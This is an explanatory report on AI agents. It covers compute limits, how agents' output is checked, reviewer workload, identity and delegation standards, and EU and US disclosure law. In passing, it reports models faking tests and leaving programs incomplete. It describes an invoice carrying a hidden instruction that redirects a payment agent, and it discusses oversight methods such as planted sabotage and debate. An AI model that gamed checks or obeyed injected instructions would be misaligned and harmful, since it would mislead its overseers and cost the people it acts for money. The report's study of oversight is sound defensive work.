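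For now, supply is the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) expects the memory shortage to push prices up further, and Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, which makes memory chips, expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. Memory made up 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Hiring a million more agents at once could therefore raise the list price used to calculate the $46 billion.

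Capacity will probably keep growing, but more slowly. The large gain of the past year came partly from the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's model, the best Blackwell system handles eight times as much agent work per chip as the older H200, and the next generation will multiply that by only about 2.2. The leading AI companies can increase their own capacity faster for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent in 2025.

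Electricity matters more for the whole population than for each agent. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If 44 per cent of that ran models, each of the 11 million digital workers in the median estimate would use about 77 watts. With the number of workers at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, each would use about 1.4 kilowatts. A hundred million workers at 77 watts would need 7.7 gigawatts, while all the world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). More efficient chips will help. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports OpenAI's claim that its first chip produces 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was compared with.

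Some forecasts far exceed the number of full digital workers these limits allow. The Standard's *China's Huawei forecasts billions of agents will dominate AI traffic by 2035* reports that Huawei, which sells computing equipment, expects 900 billion active agents by 2035. At 77 watts each, they would need nearly 7,000 times as much power as all the world's AI chips used in January 2026. Most of them would have to be much simpler than a digital worker or spend nearly all their time idle.

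## Who checks the work, and can checking keep up?

People can't read everything a large population of agents produces. Software teams keep the best records of checking, and they already check a smaller share of agents' work than before. Checking can keep up where programs do most of it, as with tested code and formal proofs. For reports, designs and advice, whether checking can keep up depends on how well AI reviewers choose what people should look at, and there is little evidence that they choose well.

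The freelance example above showed that agents can get cheaper without their work becoming cheaper to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this difference. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of verifying it can fall only so far because verification takes human time. The paper calls work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". A firm can profit from using such work unchecked while other people bear part of the harm.

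The theory is pessimistic because it assumes that trustworthy verification needs people. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects machines to do much more of the verification, and predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, such as the accuracy of the factual claims. Each view seems right for some kinds of work.

### What kind of check does the work allow?

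A program can check some work at almost no cost. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of running code against tests, checking a proof in Lean and opening a link to see whether the page exists. Checks like these can keep up with almost any number of agents, but work can pass them and still be wrong. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be the one the mathematician intended. A real page may not support the claim that cites it. Agents also sometimes cheat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites cases of models faking tests and leaving programs incomplete.

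Contracts, market reports and floor plans need an expert to check them, and how long that takes depends on the error. An expert may notice an impossible total within a minute, but if a market report leaves out a competitor, nothing on the page shows the omission, and finding it means repeating some of the research.

People can judge a business strategy, and much professional advice, only by later results, and even those may be inconclusive. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating everything that is hard to verify as one category, and a comment on the post predicts that agents will take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify long before the others. For example, testing whether a new battery lasts ten years is expensive but gives a clear answer, while it may be impossible to establish whether a company was right to stay out of the German market. METR found agents weakest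 on tasks that depend on judgement, so agents' work may be worst where it is hardest to check.

### The load on reviewers

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents that each finish 20 pieces of work a day, and reviewers read a random tenth of the 20,000 pieces for 15 minutes each. That takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. Reading everything would take 625 people. If 5 per cent of the work is flawed, the day's output contains 1,000 flawed pieces. Reviewers who never make a mistake find 100 of them, and the other 900 go out to clients. If the reviewers miss three in ten of the flawed pieces they read, 930 go out.

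Better agents make this less harmful but also make reviewing harder, because it is difficult to stay alert for rare flaws. If only 1 per cent of the work is flawed, the same 63 people find 20 flawed pieces a day between them, so each person finds about one every three days.

Random sampling is much better at measuring quality than at catching bad work. Six or seven people can read 200 pieces a day, which over a month of 20 working days is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The firm can then decide whether the work is good enough to sell. Sampling can also reveal mistakes that many agents share. If 600 of the 1,000 flawed pieces use the same out-of-date tax rate, about six will turn up in a day's sample of 200, and a program can then search the rest of the work for that rate.

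### What happened when output doubled

Programmers submit their changes in bundles called pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

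By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
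| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the total number with a written human review rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

At the company, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. Perhaps human review had caught little that tests and AI reviewers would miss, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear. These measures don't include undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain, so He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

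More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. Developers who had adopted three generations of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. The study didn't calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 per cent.

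Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. It measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. If a stage of production depends equally on AI output *M* and human effort *H*, both set to 1 at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a total output of

(½*M*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

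Doubling *M* while *H* stays the same raises total output by 21 per cent, and no increase in *M* alone can raise it by more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, and different weights would change this limit but not remove it.

Checking is only part of this bottleneck, since people also have to test software, launch it and decide what is worth releasing. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months didn't rise in any of four app marketplaces. The study is therefore good evidence that human work limits output, but weaker evidence that review in particular does.

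Open-source projects show a similar decline in scrutiny. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80 per cent where there was no detectable AI use. For accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, it fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 rate where there were signs of AI use and to 46 per cent elsewhere. Some of the work in the second group probably involved AI that left no trace.

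*On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less scrutiny. Among merged pull requests that a person and an AI wrote together, 79 per cent received no review or comment from anyone else. The choice of projects probably explains the difference, because the organisations that Bodkin and colleagues studied have staff to review each other's work, while many open-source projects have only one active developer.

### Ways to check more with the same people

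A firm can choose what its reviewers read. The table again uses the example of 20,000 pieces of work a day, 1,000 of them flawed, and assumes that people find every flaw in what they read. The AI reviewer in the last two rows also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good work.

| What people read | Pieces | Hours | Flaws caught | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 900 |
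| The riskiest tenth, containing half of all flaws | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Whatever an AI reviewer flags, if it notices 80% of flaws | 1,750 | 438 | 800 | 200 |
| The same, if it notices only 50% | 1,450 | 363 | 500 | 500 |

On these assumptions, an AI reviewer that reads everything catches eight times as many flaws as random sampling and takes less of people's time. Real AI reviewers may be much less reliable. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did, so people had rejected at least 65 per cent of the projects it passed.

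An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes the agents make, because models' errors are correlated. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence for this reason. In the last row of the table, the reviewer flags fewer pieces than in the row above, which a manager could mistake for better work. A firm can guard against this by having people read a random sample of what the AI reviewer passed, or by planting known mistakes and counting how many the reviewer finds. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI companies, which would direct an AI to sabotage research and test whether their oversight systems detect it.

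Critics catch more when they have different information from the agent that did the work. If two critics each miss 30 per cent of mistakes, only 9 per cent get past both when their misses are independent, but 30 per cent do when they miss the same ones. In the system built by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, agents set the acceptance criteria before the work starts, and the agent that writes the code can't declare it finished. The company behind the system reports a high catch rate, based on 522 sessions with its own product. Critics also can't correct a misunderstanding in the acceptance criteria. If the planner thinks the client wants a report on electric bicycles when she asked about cargo bikes, the critics will approve a flawless report on electric bicycles.

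An agent can also break its work into claims that a program can check. If each figure in the market report described earlier had come with its source, currency and period, a program would have detected the clash between calendar and financial years, even if the totals looked plausible.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested auditable claims in a simulation with two GPT-4.1 agents. A trader proposed a trade and could attach claims about its purpose, its risk, its exposure to price changes and the trader's confidence. A risk manager then checked some of the claims at random. Suppose a false claim gains the trader *V* if it succeeds and costs it *L* if the risk manager detects it. If honest and false claims take equal effort to write, lying doesn't pay when the chance of detection is at least

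*V* / (*V* + *L*)

If an undetected false claim gains 100 and a detected one brings a penalty of 900, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to make false claims. If a check finds only half of false claims, the risk manager has to check a fifth of proposals to reach that 10 per cent.

When the trader could attach claims, the risk manager approved many more acceptable trades close to the risk limit and still approved few bad ones. Approvals of these acceptable trades fell sharply without claims, but largely because the rules told the risk manager to reject unclear proposals that lacked them. Penalties also deter only deliberate lies, so an agent that sincerely believes a wrong figure will still attach it, and a form can't show whether a strategy is sensible.

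Risk-based sampling, the second row of the table, directs reviewers to the work most likely to contain mistakes or do harm. Bodkin and colleagues recommend combining it with random audits, so that an organisation can still measure trends. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90. In practice, riskier work often doesn't get more scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* found that projects approved changes made with AI faster, and with less scrutiny, when the contributors had little stake in the code than when they were core members. Even a good risk score misses work that is wrong but confidently worded and well formatted.

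Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test people rather than documents. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or software at short notice and ask those responsible to explain it without AI help, as in an oral examination. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Nobody has tried the audits at a leading AI company. Even people who understand a piece of work well can miss its mistakes.

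In debate, two agents argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it. For example, one agent could point to the page of a source where the financial year changes, and the judge would need to read only that page.

The debate among four agents described earlier was only slightly more accurate than one model voting on its own answers, and the experiment didn't test whether debate helps a less knowledgeable judge. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues see progress on scalable oversight in limited experiments but know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. Debate's main weakness is the judge, who may choose a worse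 answer because it was argued better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people hardly notice when a persuasive AI says something false. Debate should work best when the judge can settle the dispute by looking up a fact, which isn't possible for much strategic advice.

### Is human work checked any better?

Most human work gets little checking too. Nobody inspects each of a dentist's fillings or reads every letter an accountant sends. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment even before the push to use AI. Requiring people to review everything an agent does would therefore be unreasonable. But clients accept unchecked work from professionals because those professionals have training, reputations and legal liability, which carry over to agents only in part.

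A medical licence is informative even though the exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, because people who pass after years of supervised practice usually have the other abilities too. Test results are weaker evidence for agents, which can do well on a test and badly on a similar real task. However, a firm can give an agent 10,000 test cases, more than any human candidate could complete, and the result applies to every copy with the same model, tools and instructions until the developer changes the model.

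A consultant takes care partly because bad advice could lose her clients for years. An AI agent has no career to protect, but its developer and the firm that sells its work have reputations to protect. Their incentive to prevent mistakes is strong when mistakes come to light quickly, as when a program crashes, but weak when they emerge after five years or never.

Liability can also fall on a firm or an insurer, though not on the agent itself (a later section covers the law). Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by guaranteeing the results of agents' work and insuring customers against failures. An insurer would need reliable error rates to set a price. Random sampling can supply them where reviewers can recognise a mistake, but not for work such as a ten-year business strategy.

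Making a particular person responsible may also improve the checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Accountability helps only if the reviewer has enough time. Someone with twice as many pull requests to approve may feel just as responsible and still skim them.

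The supply of competent reviewers may shrink too. Professionals usually learn to judge work by first doing routine work themselves, and Catalini and colleagues argue that firms which automate junior jobs will later lack experienced people to check the agents. This is a prediction, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, the skills a reviewer needs most. Learning one library is a small part of a career, and firms could train juniors to review from the start, but they would have to pay separately for training that juniors used to get by doing routine work.

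## How can others know which agent they face and whom it acts for?

Apps already use most of the technology needed to check an agent's identity and permissions when one service accesses another on a person's behalf. But there is no agreed way to apply it to agents yet, and the checks become weaker when one agent delegates work to another. Even a perfect credential shows only what an agent is allowed to do, not whether it is doing what its principal wants.

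### A message to the bank

Suppose a bank receives a message from an AI agent that claims to represent Ruth, one of the bank's clients. It asks for her statements for the past year and for a transfer of £400 to her savings account. The bank has to establish:

- which agent is writing
- who its principal is
- what the principal allows it to do
- whether that permission still stands
- whom to contact if the agent makes a mistake

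A message alone does little to show which agent sent it or whom that agent acts for. People can't reliably recognise an AI in a short exchange, let alone tell one agent from another. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, points out that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same prompt, so its behaviour can't identify it either.

Ruth could give the agent her password, but the bank could not then tell the agent from Ruth, and the agent could do everything she can. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against this in August 2026. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, explains NIST's concern that shared credentials make it hard to establish who carried out an action, which matters a great deal in finance and medicine.

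### People who get jobs under false names

Employers who hire remote workers have a similar problem with people, and their usual checks can fail. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at 309 American companies. According to the Department of Justice, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops in her home so that workers logging in from abroad appeared to be in the United States.

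KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff in security, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check found nothing wrong because the applicant used a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed the fraud only when the new employee's laptop started loading malicious software.

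The checks confirmed that the identity existed, that the face on the screen matched the photograph and that the laptop was in the right country, but not that the person named in the documents was doing the work. An agent with a human accomplice to do the interviews could exploit the same gap, although these cases don't show that any agent has done so.

### An authenticated delegation, step by step

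*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better way for Ruth's agent to approach the bank. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give one service limited access to her data at another, as when a calendar app reads an airline booking. It also uses OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth with information about who the person is.

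1. Ruth logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is. It issues a token (a small signed record) about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token with a unique identifier, and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to both other tokens and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it. She signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that she signed it and that nobody has changed it since.
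4. The agent sends the tokens to the bank with its request. The bank checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation refers to this client and this agent, and compares the request with the limits.
5. The bank carries out the request or refuses it, and records what happened. The delegation token can include an address for such records, so that Ruth can see them too.
6. If Ruth changes her mind, she revokes the delegation, and the bank refuses the agent's next request.

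The bank knows how to reach Ruth, but a stranger who deals with her agent may not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the solution to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing her name to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold Ruth's identity and disclose it only when something goes wrong.

The limits in the delegation must be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. Software can enforce "read both accounts and move up to £500 a month into savings", but not "look after my savings". South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn a plain instruction into precise rules, which the user then checks. If a fraudster later tricks the agent, the bank's software still blocks anything outside the rules.

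South and colleagues warn, as does NIST, that people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading. Asking Ruth to approve every action would therefore be safer in theory, but perhaps not in practice. @IT describes an alternative that NIST favors, in which the user approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves the plan.

Revocation works only if the bank checks for it. Suppose the bank instead accepts any delegation that hasn't expired, and a malfunctioning agent makes one request a second. After Ruth revokes the delegation, the agent can still make up to 600 requests if the delegation lasts ten minutes, or up to 86,400 if it lasts a day. This is a good reason to use delegations that last only as long as the task.

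Stopping an agent can also mean revoking its access in many places at once. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants noted that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can reach several connected services. NIST's report on the workshop lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention.

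### What a valid credential doesn't prove

A credential shows that an agent holds a particular secret key. Anyone who copies the key can pass as that agent, and the developer can replace the model behind it without changing the key. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would therefore include the software version and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model in the agent's ID. A bank dealing with the agent could then see that the model had changed, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the updated agent as much as the old one. It would also need proof that the fingerprint matches the software actually running, which requires special hardware.

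An agent with valid credentials can also do the wrong thing. Suppose Ruth lets her agent pay invoices of up to £500, and a fraudster sends one with a hidden instruction to use a different account number. The agent follows it, and the bank pays the fraudster because the signature is genuine, the amount is within the limit and the permission is current. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack. Ruth could have prevented it with a list of approved payees, but she would have had to think of that beforehand.

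Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. They cite TRUSTe as an example of how certification can fail. The company certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make, and one study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than others. A certificate for an agent would be only as reliable as the checks behind it, and nobody yet knows how to check many of the properties a client would care about.

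### When one agent hires another

Suppose Ruth's assistant hires a tax agent from another firm. The tax agent hires a document collector from a third firm, and the collector writes to the bank. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, examines chains like this.

Each agent should pass on less authority than it has. Ruth lets her assistant read all her accounts and move up to £500. The assistant gives the tax agent permission only to read statements, and the tax agent gives the collector permission only to download twelve statements within the next hour. A hijacked collector could then leak those statements but couldn't move any money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that each agent in the chain can restrict further. The bank would also need to know that the collector is working for Ruth. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth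 token can't link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it, which is one reason they want separate agent IDs.

Supervision gets weaker along the chain. Ruth's assistant has no agreement with the collector, which may be hidden from it because the tax agent's firm may want to keep its suppliers secret. In the DeepMind proposal, the tax agent checks the collector's work and signs a report, which the assistant relies on. If the tax agent signs without checking, nobody further up will notice. Each agent may also pass on any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, even when it no longer matches what Ruth meant.

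Responsibility is supposed to pass back up the chain. If the collector's mistake costs Ruth money, she claims from the firm behind her assistant, which claims from the tax agent's firm, which claims from the collector's. This fails if one of the firms has disappeared or can't pay. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains can produce an "accountability vacuum", and propose "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything done further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

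An agent has no money of its own, so accepting liability has to mean that the firm behind it pays. Firms will probably want a higher fee for this, and asking Ruth for new authority too often would bring back the problem of careless approvals. Firebreaks seem most practical where a firm already sells the whole service under its own name, as a builder does when he answers for his subcontractors. (The next section covers who is liable in law, and when an agent has to disclose that it is an AI.)

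### What the protocols settle

Agents from different companies need common protocols, or rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to tools, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) to connect agents to each other. The table follows the February 2026 assessment by Tomašev and colleagues and includes two newer protocols for payments and shopping.

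| Protocol | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | How an agent finds and uses tools and data | Fine limits within a tool, long chains of delegation, reputation, liability |
| A2A | How agents find each other, hand over tasks and report progress | Proof that a finished task is correct, and a standard way to agree on scope, price and liability |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A signed permission to spend up to a limit | Whether the work was any good, and how to get money back |
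| Universal Commerce Protocol | Shopping, from finding a product to paying for it | Work that isn't a purchase |

MCP and A2A, used with OAuth, can handle much of the bank's basic check. They help much less in judging whether an unfamiliar agent does good work. Under A2A, for example, the client's agent accepts a task as finished when the other agent marks it finished.

Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) compared nine protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* and found no universal standard. They expect several layers of protocols to work together in the long run, because a single protocol is unlikely to be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once. They also list privacy and policy enforcement as open problems.

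### The state of the standards

NIST's project on agent identity is still at an early stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how an agent could prove its authority, be linked to a human identity and have its keys revoked. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth (2026) set out ten principles, based partly on those responses, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

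According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes are higher, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practice guide with worked examples.

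NIST says that organisations can already issue tightly limited tokens for a particular recipient, and in September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, said that the identity systems agents depend on were still maturing.

Work on tracing chains of agents is further behind than work on agent identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two existing groups discussed agent identity at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Delegation and traceability had only a "birds of a feather" session, which the organisation often holds before it decides whether to set up a working group. A company can therefore build good controls for its own agents now, but a bank contacted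 by a stranger's agent at the end of a long chain will probably have to wait for a standard way to trace that chain.

### Why cheap copies undermine reputation and voting

An agent's good record can mislead customers, because its operator can start many copies under different names and keep only those that happen to do well. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 per cent of jobs, and its operator starts 1,000 copies on a marketplace. About 28 of them will succeed at all of their first ten jobs, because 0.7^10 is about 0.028. The operator then closes the other accounts and advertises the ones with perfect records. Their reviews are all genuine, but these agents will still fail at about three in ten of their later jobs.

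Copies of an agent can also review each other or vote. If 100 residents answer an online poll about a new road and one opponent adds 1,000 agents, the agents cast 91 per cent of the votes. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues cite a case from 2024 in which US prosecutors accused a man of taking millions of dollars from music streaming by generating songs and playing them through many fake accounts.

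Tying each agent to its principal solves most of the marketplace problem, because all 1,000 copies then share one record and customers see the true success rate of 70 per cent. Requiring a £50 deposit for each new account also helps, because 1,000 copies would then need £50,000. But neither measure suits an online poll, where people shouldn't have to pay or give their names. Tying agents to principals also fails if the operator can invent new principals, and registering another company is cheap in many countries.

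### Proving personhood without a name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way for people to prove that they are human without identifying themselves. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, and then puts one on her phone. When she joins a website, the phone proves that she holds a valid credential and creates a pseudonym for that site. One way to compute the pseudonym is

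pseudonym = *f*(*s*, site)

where *s* is a secret number on her phone and *f* is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A site always gets the same pseudonym from her, so she can't use the credential to open a second account there. Two sites get unrelated pseudonyms and can't use them to link her accounts. The phone relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Because the issuer never learns *s*, it can't tell which sites she uses either.

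The credential limits how many accounts a person can have, but it doesn't prove that a human is using them. Ruth could let an agent post under her pseudonym, or sell her credential. But a buyer who wanted 1,000 votes would need 1,000 willing people, which would cost £20,000 at £20 each and be hard to keep secret. The credential wouldn't have stopped the North Korean workers, who were real people. To catch them, an employer would have needed to know who was at the keyboard.

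South and colleagues suggest combining personhood credentials with delegation, so that a site could admit an agent if it acts for a verified person. A forum could then allow one agent per member instead of banning all agents.

### Privacy and exclusion

Any system that identifies agents also collects information about the people they act for. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and that leaked records could help attackers choose valuable targets. A log of everything Ruth's agent did for a year would reveal her doctor, her debts and her holiday plans.

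One option is to ask only for what each purpose requires. A forum's moderators need to know that a member is one person, and a pseudonym is enough for that. A wine merchant needs to know that a customer is an adult. South and colleagues explain that verifiable credentials, an alternative to OpenID tokens, let people prove single facts like this and don't always involve a central provider that could see every login. They take more work to deploy at scale than OpenID tokens do.

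This reply works well for forums and polls but only partly for the bank, which needs Ruth's name and a log of what her agent did. The log shows who caused a loss, but it also reveals her private life. An intermediary can restrict who reads it, but Ruth then has to trust the intermediary.

The other objection is that some people couldn't get a credential. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have no smartphone or don't want to give a face scan. To address this, Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers that use different methods. This weakens the limit on accounts, since someone could collect a credential from each of five issuers, but five accounts are still far fewer than 1,000.

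Having several issuers doesn't help people whom all of them turn away. Losing access to a discussion forum would be a nuisance for them, but being unable to use a bank or a benefits office could be a disaster, so banks and benefits offices would have to keep a counter with a human clerk.

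## Who answers for an agent's work, and what do the law and the professions allow?

Companies may soon be able to build an AI agent that passes as a human colleague for months, but in the European Union it would usually be illegal to use one without disclosing that it is an AI. American disclosure rules are narrower, and few of them cover an agent that works among a company's own staff. The few rulings so far tend to hold businesses responsible for bad advice they give people through AI, though developers of general chatbots have had more success in court.

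### When an agent has to disclose that it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under its first paragraph, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company that sells a system, or puts it to use, under its own name, so a firm that builds an agent for its own office counts as one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent that makes bookings, answers letters or negotiates must disclose whom it acts for. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

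Providers don't have to disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission reads this exception narrowly, and calling a chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough. The exception doesn't help an agent that passes as human, because people can't easily tell that it is an AI. Other exceptions cover some police systems, messages between machines, and scientific research, the last of which keeps Turing tests legal.

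The most important exception for knowledge work covers messages that the client's main human contact has properly reviewed and sent. A client could therefore receive an agent's work for years without being told that an agent produced it, as long as her adviser properly reviews it first.

The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, didn't postpone the duty to disclose. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Generative systems already on the market also had until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

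American rules differ by state. Eichen and Leong, in *Chatbot laws*, count 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Many of these laws deal with AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. According to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Washington's law goes furthest by requiring providers to stop their chatbots from telling any user that they are human. The table combines these laws with the broader rules of Utah (described in an earlier DLA Piper note, 2026) and Maine (described in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*).

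| Rule | Whom it binds | When they must disclose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI that interacts with people | By the first interaction | Not if the AI is obvious |
| Utah, sales | Sellers who use generative AI with consumers | When the consumer asks | Not if they have already disclosed it clearly |
| Utah, professions | Professionals the state regulates | At the start | High-risk interactions only |
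| Maine | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could think it is a person | No set time or frequency |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | At regular intervals | Companions only |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Providers of AI companions | During conversations | Not customer service or productivity tools |

Suppose a company gives an agent the name Daniel and puts it in the accounts departments of its Paris and Seattle offices. In Paris, its colleagues have a right to know that Daniel is an AI. In Seattle, none of the rules in the table would help them, because they aren't consumers and Daniel isn't a companion. (Other law still applies, such as the law of fraud if the company lies about Daniel to win a contract.)

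If customers would leave a service on learning that it uses AI, that is a reason to tell them, even though some will then turn down good advice. Briefly's *Want to opt out of AI?* quotes a critic named Castro, who objects that disclosure puts customers off useful services, such as an electrician's AI that tells customers when he is available. Castro may be right about this effect, since the experiments described earlier found that people trusted medical advice less when they believed AI was involved.

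### The airline's chatbot

The best-known case about an AI's bad advice began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but didn't get a refund.

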